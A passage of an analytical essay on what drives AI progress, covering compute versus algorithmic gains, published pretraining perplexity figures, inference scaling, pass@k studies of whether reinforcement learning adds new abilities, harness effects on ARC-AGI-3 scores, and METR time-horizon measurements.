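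This approach can't identify the inventions responsible, because its equation uses the date as a proxy for everything it leaves out. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency the models lost each time. Together, these innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving more than 99% of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

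Researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading earlier design for text, at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing used. When they extrapolated to the scale of large modern models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small test, and its advantage grows fivefold with every hundredfold increase in computing. It would be 10 times as efficient with 100 times the computing, and 50 times as efficient with 10,000 times the computing. The same design would seem a modest improvement to a researcher with a small computer and a breakthrough to a company with a huge one. Because the company needs both the design and the computer to get the fiftyfold gain, there is no single correct way to divide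 the credit between them.

The finding also weakens Morris's suspicion that the transformer was replaceable, because he cited a small model, where a difference between designs would be hardest to see.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague tried to separate the effects of better models and better data. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations. They report that newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44 times overall, or 1.9 times a year, and data accounts for two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

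This result supports Morris's view that AI advances by finding new data. But much of the improvement in data came from new ways of extracting and filtering text, which are also inventions. Franco and colleagues suggest that the human contribution moves rather than shrinks as systems learn more, mostly to areas that the usual measures don't record. Filtering web pages is a good example.

The experiment was small. Its largest training runs used 10^19 operations, and its tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. If some methods help only at large scale, as Gundlach's team found, the experiment probably understates how much new designs improve the most advanced models.

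The choice of estimate changes the division of credit considerably. The table keeps the growth of physical computing at 5 times a year.

| Estimate of efficiency gains | Gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | ×1.8 | ×9 | 73% |
| Patel and Han, small models | ×1.9 | ×9 | 72% |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | ×2.8 | ×14 | 61% |
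| Ho and colleagues, fast end | ×5.3 | ×26 | 49% |

Under these assumptions, larger computers account for between half and three quarters of the growth. This substantially supports the view that developers mostly scaled up what they had, but methods make a large contribution even in the first row.

Methods and computing are also harder to separate than the percentages suggest, because developers need computing to discover better methods. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes new algorithms as mostly "discoveries along the path of scaling" and says that researchers with more computing tend to make more of them. But OpenAI also needed a method that would improve with scale before it could benefit from scaling it. The essay opens with a 2023 research project whose first results convinced Pachocki that the company could scale up the training of reasoning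 models.

Not every leading developer has increased its training computing 5 times a year, either. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, are about 2 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times as much training computing as GPT-4. Growth of 5 times a year would have meant more than 125 times as much. Nearly all of their advantage over GPT-4 must then come from something other than a bigger training run, such as better data, better methods or more computing per answer.

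### How well the models predict

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published how well each of its models predicted the next token after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Companies normally keep this measure of progress secret. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data.

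He also calls the predictor a "compressor", because the two are equivalent. A program can store a file in fewer bits if it can predict most of what comes next. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models and found that their average benchmark scores rose roughly in a straight line with how well the models compressed text.

Log-perplexity is the average of the penalty that models minimise in pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token:

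log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 25%, the penalties are 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, which gives a perplexity of about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI saw appear as the score fell. The perplexities in the table are calculated from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

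| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 applies to every token, so it adds up to 230 over a file of 1,000 tokens. The newer model therefore gives the whole file a probability about 10^100 (e^230) times as high. It could also store the file in about 23% less space than the older model.

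The number of people using ChatGPT can't directly affect this score. The test uses no written prompt or harness, so better prompting or a better harness can't improve the score either. Users pay for some of the computers that OpenAI trains on, but the series still measures a change in the models themselves.

The score has improved faster since February 2026. Researchers at METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast.

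The slow period counts against the view that AI improves mainly because developers pretrain ever larger models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. In those years, OpenAI's models went from failing most high-school competition problems to reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

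Kaplan made the same point with numbers when he published Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese report gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

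| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a larger pretrained model, predicted code better than the other three and scored 10 points higher on the index than GPT-4o. But o1 gained 15.5 points without predicting code any better. In this case, training a model to reason raised its score more than a bigger pretraining run did, although o1 also uses more computing on each answer.

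There are good reasons to read OpenAI's series cautiously. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Mowshowitz warns that the figures may not be adjusted for this. He also reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Code is also a narrow kind of text, and Pachocki concedes that results on code are a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3.

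Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero error, and nobody knows how low a perfect predictor would score. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if that limit were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30.

The rapid fall in 2026 also doesn't show whether methods or money produced it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI's help with the work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation than the METR chart might suggest, which is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem early in 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing at once. According to *GPT 6*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar in April, when he described GPT-5.5 as a new pretrained base into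 which "maybe two years' worth of research" had gone.

That would explain the bend without a sudden discovery. But GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's test, so most of the fall came later. gw thinks OpenAI was using up its spare computing during that later period. The outside evidence therefore suggests that computing accounts for a large share of the 2026 gain, but it isn't enough to estimate how large.

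### Paying for longer answers

A developer pays for training once, but inference compute costs money every time a model answers. Ord has argued that much of the recent gain comes from letting models think for longer. If so, better scores partly reflect higher spending on each question. He also argues that the cost of AI's work is rising exponentially, and that some models already cost almost as much per hour of work as a person.

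In two 2024 results, more computing raised the scores of OpenAI's models, but each further point took more computing than the last. On the AIME, o1 scored 9 points higher with 64 attempts at each problem than with one, or 1.5 points for each of the six doublings. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 gained 11.8 points from 172 times as much computing, or about 1.6 points per doubling.

Extra spending does less to explain o1's much larger lead over GPT-4o, which o1 had even with a single attempt at each problem. o1's attempts were longer, so part of the lead came from inference compute. But OpenAI also had to train o1 to use the extra length well. Chollet similarly thought that o3 owed its success to more than computing power. The new training and the longer answers improved results much more together than either would have alone.

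Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined a larger set of data. On three of its four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, scores for reasoning models jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as scores for other models. But developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all within a few months, so these trends also can't show how much each change contributed.

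The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of programming tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The result fits Ord's argument, because a model can't raise its score by using more computing if the test limits its attempts. It also fits Epoch AI's own suggestion that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. An acceleration could also have gone unnoticed, because there is only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

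Longer answers can't explain all the recent progress. A model can't write out its reasoning before each prediction in a perplexity test, so the 2026 improvement in perplexity must have had another cause. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that better pretraining had made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they didn't reason in words. This is OpenAI's own account of unpublished results, but its later perplexity figures agree with it.

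To check whether rising spending explains why agents can now complete longer tasks, a reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested comparing how fast the cost of running the agents doubles with how fast the length of the tasks doubles. Suppose an agent's longest task grows from one hour of human work to eight, and the cost of running the agent on it rises from $5 to $40. Each hour of work still costs $5, so the agent can do more without becoming more expensive relative to a person. If the cost rose to $400 instead, each hour would cost $50, and the longer tasks would soon cost more than hiring someone.

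### Falling prices and rising budgets

The cost of a fixed result, by contrast, has fallen. In November 2025 Gundlach and other colleagues published *The Price of Progress*, which applies something like Nordhaus's method to AI by tracking the price of reaching the same benchmark score. They found that this price was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from companies cutting their prices to compete. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year. This is close to Ho's team's central estimate for training, though the two estimates measure different things.

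The price of a given result can fall while the most ambitious projects become more expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million on its Navier–Stokes effort. If the price of such work fell as quickly as the price of benchmark scores, the same effort would cost between $15,000 and $120,000 three years later, though OpenAI would probably be spending millions on a harder problem by then.

The two trends do not correspond neatly to the two sides of the larger dispute. A falling price brings an existing ability to more people, but engineers usually have to improve the technology to lower the price. A rising budget can give one laboratory an ability that nobody had before, even though it may seem to buy only more of the same.

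### When a larger budget buys a new ability

GPT-3 gained new abilities from more computing, and a steady fall in errors can likewise let a system complete long jobs that it almost always failed before. Suppose a larger training run, using the same method, reduces the share of steps in which a system makes a mistake from 2% to 0.2%. On a 500-step job in which any mistake is fatal, its chance of success rises from about 1 in 24,000 (0.98^500) to 37% (0.998^500).

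OpenAI's experience with mathematics looks like an example of this. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Pachocki said that after it switched to the model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. OpenAI may also have changed how it trained the model after pretraining, or how long it let the model work, so better prediction may not explain all of the improvement. Nobody had known that this would happen at 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

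A developer could properly separate the effects of methods and spending only by training four models: one with 2022 methods and a 2022 budget, one with 2026 methods and a 2026 budget, and the two mixed combinations. All four would have to use the same amount of computing per answer. The gains would come from spending if the model with 2022 methods and a 2026 budget matched today's best models, and from new methods if the model with 2026 methods and a 2022 budget did. If only the model with 2026 methods and a 2026 budget matched them, both would have been necessary.

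Patel and Han ran a grid of this kind, but with 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 in a modern training run. No company has much reason to spend a modern budget on obsolete methods, so for now the best substitute for a grid at that scale is to look for companies that adopted the same method at different times.

In a recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's scores on a combined benchmark index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. METR attributed most of Anthropic's extra progress to AI help with programming. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic instead benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning, since AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's earlier acceleration.

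If the industry's growing budgets were the main cause, the two companies should have sped up at about the same time. They sped up a year or more apart, which fits a new method better, though the data are noisy and cover only two companies. But according to Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost the same pretraining loss, so later stages of training were already improving Claude well before its scores began to rise faster.

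## Whether the abilities were already in the models

According to Kaplan's figures, reinforcement learning raised o1 far above GPT-4o on a broad index without making it better at predicting code. The figures don't show whether the training taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or made it reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, most of the ability came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning only brought it out.

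### Counting many attempts

Researchers try to tell these apart by letting a model attempt each problem many times. They compare the trained model with its base model, the version from which the reinforcement learning started. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. For a base model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts, pass@256 is about 99.4%. Training that raises the single-attempt rate to 60% makes the model far more useful, but by this measure it adds no new ability. If the base rate is zero, pass@k is zero for every k, and a rise to 60% is a new ability.

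| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 27.6% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even 256 attempts are often too few to distinguish a very low success rate from zero, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all of them more than three quarters of the time.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers would include a correct one:

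estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. When k is large, the average pass@k over a benchmark approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

### Where the curves cross

The best-known results come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, and mathematics with pictures. The models were mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks, and up to 1,024 on two small competition sets.

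The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of practice problems a 7-billion-weight model solved in one attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

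The lists of problems each model solved show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach but doesn't give it new ones.

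The measure Yue's team used can detect new ability. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the written-out reasoning of a stronger one, raised success rates whether models had few attempts or many. But the team's figures also include exceptions. On one easier benchmark, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. The models were also small by commercial standards, and the team left open whether much more training would change the outcome.

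### Longer training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a 2025 project whose developers contend that long training across varied subjects does extend what a model can solve, according to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026). Yang tested their 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with another model's training set. It beat its base model by 11.4 points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128, so ProRL also shows a crossover. Two 7-billion-weight models from other teams showed no clear loss at any number of attempts.

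The net figure for ProRL combines gains and losses. ProRL failed every time on 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once, and Yang's figures imply that it solved about 11 that the base model had missed. The effect also varied widely between two AIME problems, each of which the base model had solved in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL succeeded in 105 attempts on one and in none on the other. On the problems it could no longer solve, it usually kept giving the same wrong answer.

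Yang also found that the crossings in the original work are less certain than they appear. Four of the models Yue's team had used crossed their base models between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one crossing passed a statistical test, and only narrowly. The limit on answer length also matters. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit before finishing in 30.6% of its attempts, against 12.2% for a trained version, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. On the same problems, the crossing was absent at 8,000 tokens, visible but not statistically supported at 16,000, and statistically supported at 32,000.

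In Yang's own experiments, four short reinforcement learning runs on a small model fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096. They trailed by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. This is good evidence that these runs added very little coverage, though such a small gap only weakly supports the claim that reinforcement learning destroys ability.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the usual training method is poorly suited to expanding the range of problems a model can solve. Developers typically generate 8 or 16 answers per problem. If even one of 8 is right, the model's success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem therefore can't extend what the model can solve and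 can only narrow the range of answers it tries. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, penalising the wrong answers, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

They also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. The 256 failures don't prove that the base model could never solve those problems, since a model with a success rate of about 1% could also fail that many times. Their full method brought a modest improvement. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained this way solved three more of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME than the base model did, and on the other three benchmarks it was level or at most 0.4 points ahead.

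Two other results are harder to explain as sharpening. *RL Grokking Recipe* used tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first gave a model a partial signal to learn from, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it found the key strategy, and its score rose by nearly 100 points. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to write formal specifications for computer programs. In 256 attempts, the trained version solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained version solved more problems in 8 attempts than the starting model did in 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on 1 that the starting model solved.

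In two other studies, reinforcement learning rarely or never took a model beyond what its base model could already do. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. Reinforcement learning rarely corrected a kind of mistake that the base model had made in all 64 attempts, and neither a different reward nor more training helped. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 grade-school problems that it had previously got wrong, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The physics result is stronger evidence, because latent ability is easier to find on grade-school problems.

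These results conflict less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning can only improve a model that occasionally earns a reward, or at least partial credit. The model in *RL Grokking Recipe* received partial credit, and the one in *AuXSpec* had already been trained on examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) shows the same dependence in a controlled setting, where models had to chain several small calculations together. Reinforcement learning taught them to handle chains of three to five if they had already seen chains of two. Models that had seen no chains didn't improve at all, even though they could do each calculation separately. (The researchers note that this is in tension with an earlier result, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.) *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found strong gains on individual mathematical skills but none on some problems that combined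 them.

Reinforcement learning seems able to build new abilities from partial ones, which usually come from pretraining. The claim that it can never add an ability is therefore too strong, but so is crediting it with everything a trained model can do.

### Lucky guesses

A base model's score at large k could also overstate its latent ability, because most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, which a model can reach by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random from that range would get the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

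To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that the model solved in under 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution, as did five of six clear cases from the AIME. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing isn't the main explanation for the correct answers.

Wen and colleagues proposed a more systematic remedy in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, uses the same formula but counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. Since reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical, another language model judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by inserting errors into the reasoning, and their approval rate hardly changed.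 Approval depended mostly on whether the final answer agreed with the working above it, so the measure can't yet settle how much of a base model's success is luck.

Programming avoids most of this problem, because guessed code almost never passes a full set of tests. Yue's team found the same crossing in programming as in mathematics.

### One model, two scores

A model's score can also rise a lot with no training at all. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques for this, including better prompts, tools, scaffolding and methods of choosing among several answers. It also covered additional training, which typically cost under 1% as much as the original run. For each technique, it estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most were worth more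 than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The survey included no new experiments and predates reasoning models, so its estimates describe an earlier period, but they show that elicitation was already a large part of progress in the year after ChatGPT.

A much cleaner example came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize published two headline scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from the same model in different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can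 reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort in both, it scored 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter. Astra could already work out the games, but the Standard harness kept making it lose track of its reasoning, so none of the gain was new ability in the model.

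The harness doesn't account for the whole score, however. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. A change of harness can't explain that 55-point gain.

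OpenAI had already tried similar settings on the older model, Sol. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled its score. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. By OpenAI's own account, then, Sol had considerable ability that its original score didn't show. But if the tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would have reached only about 23%, well below Astra's score in the less helpful harness. Elicitation explains a good part of the headline number, but a large difference between the two models remains.

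### Whether reliability is an ability

If the sharpening account were entirely right, and reinforcement learning had only raised models' success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%, would that count as a new capability?

Whether a model already had an ability depends on whether anything can check its answers. With a perfect checker, a model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average to get a correct result. Training that raises the rate to 60% cuts the average to fewer than two, a thirtyfold reduction, but the base model could already do the job. Proofs in Lean and programs with thorough tests come close to having a perfect checker. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can even do harm in such fields, because a model that has lost its rare correct solutions is less useful for a long search.

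If a model is right 2% of the time, someone who asks it for a diagnosis 256 times will almost certainly get the right one at least once. But they will also get about 250 wrong answers, and without a checker they can't tell which are right. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model is right 60% of the time, that method works very well, because the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. Somewhere between 2% and 60%, the model becomes useful to people who don't already know the answer.

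Reliability also compounds over a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps, the base model gets each one right 2% of the time, and nobody can check the work until the end. Its chance of finishing correctly is 0.02^10, or about one in 100 quadrillion. If training raises the success rate to 60% per step, the chance rises to 0.6%, and 256 attempts at the whole job would succeed at least once about 79% of the time. The model could already do each step, but training made the complete job feasible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this obstacle the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that models gain new abilities when reinforcement learning improves their existing ones enough to overcome it.

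With a checker after every step, the base model would complete the task in about 500 attempts, as a defender of the latent view can point out. It lacks the ability without that checker, so any claim about capability has to specify the setting. Most office work has no such checker. For that work, reliability is itself a capability, and the sense in which the model could already do the work is of no use to an employer.

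The latent view also bears less on the larger dispute than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it rests on comparing a trained model with its own base model, which may be only months old. Even if every solution Astra finds were already in its base model, that wouldn't show that any model from 2022 contained them.

### An experiment that would decide

A good test would use problems written after the models' training data was collected, with answers that are hard to guess and easy for a program to check. Researchers would give the base model thousands of attempts at each problem, with the best prompt and harness they could find and a token limit high enough for it to finish its answers. *POPE* (2026), which studies training on hard problems, let its base model write up to 32,000 tokens for this reason. Researchers would then set aside the problems the model never solved, train it with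 reinforcement learning for far longer than Yue's team did, and test the trained model on those problems. The training could not include those problems or close copies of them.

The sharpening account would be right if the trained model still failed on nearly all of these problems, and wrong for any practical purpose if it solved many of them in most of its attempts. A model that fails 4,096 times in a row probably has a true success rate of at most about 0.07%, so a rise to 60% would be at least an 800-fold increase. A tiny chance of producing a solution doesn't show that the model already had the ability, because a random text generator also has some chance of producing it.

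The researchers should report gains and losses separately, since a net score would hide ProRL's 11 newly solved problems. They should also use their budget to test more problems rather than make more attempts at a few, because Yang shows that a difference of about one point can take thousands of problems to confirm. Comparing the results with those of a second model, trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, would show whether any new ability came from reinforcement learning in particular.

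To find out whether older models already had today's abilities, the same researchers would have to give today's problems to base models from each year since 2022. If a 2022 model solved them within a few thousand attempts, the progress since then would be mostly in reliability. If it solved none and each later model solved more, pretraining would have added abilities. Only the developers could run this test on the leading models, because they have not released most of the base versions.

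## Measuring what the best systems can do

Outsiders can't give today's problems to the base models of 2022, so they judge progress mainly from each new model's scores at release. Critics have many objections to these scores. Some imply that the best systems are less able than they look, and others that the systems are improving more slowly than the trend suggests. Very few imply that the systems aren't improving at all, which would have to be true for wider use alone to explain the gains.

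### How long a task a model can finish

The most influential measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in programming, and treats the time people need as the difficulty of the task. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and the slope b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

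The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With an invented slope of 0.6, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes therefore has an 80% horizon of 320 / 2^2.31, or about 65 minutes. Stricter requirements shorten the horizon much further:

| Required success rate | Horizon on the invented curve |
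|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% | 65 minutes |
| 95% | 11 minutes |
| 99% | under 2 minutes |

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar because the main problem with these systems is reliability. He adds that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. The table supports his concern by showing how much a headline figure of several hours can mislead an employer. But requiring a higher success rate doesn't by itself imply slower progress. If the slope of the curve stays the same, the time horizons at all success rates double together.

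The 50% and 80% horizons don't always grow at the same rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. For Opus 4.5, which came out three months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had grown by two minutes.

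One reader of tdo's post noted that a forecast in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would get there that year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours early in 2026, as Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 80% horizon clearly rose very fast after hardly moving. One or two releases are too few to establish a trend at either success rate.

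### From thirty seconds to twelve hours

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The first and last figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the others from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the original set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
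| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs both tasks the model completes and tasks the model fails. If a model completed every task, the results would be equally consistent with a horizon of a week or a year. David Rein of METR has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

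METR had already tried to raise this ceiling. Its January 2026 revision increased the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, according to a METR staff member's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

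This uncertainty affects the estimated horizon much more than its long-run growth rate. The horizon rose from 30 seconds at ChatGPT's launch to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. That is 10.5 doublings in about 38 months, or one every 3.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, the doubling time was 4.1 months, and if it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 2.9 months. Over a short period, the same uncertainty makes the growth rate impossible to determine. Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier, but Lee points out that this apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

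The choice of tasks also changes the rate. METR compared the doubling times on its old and new tasks:

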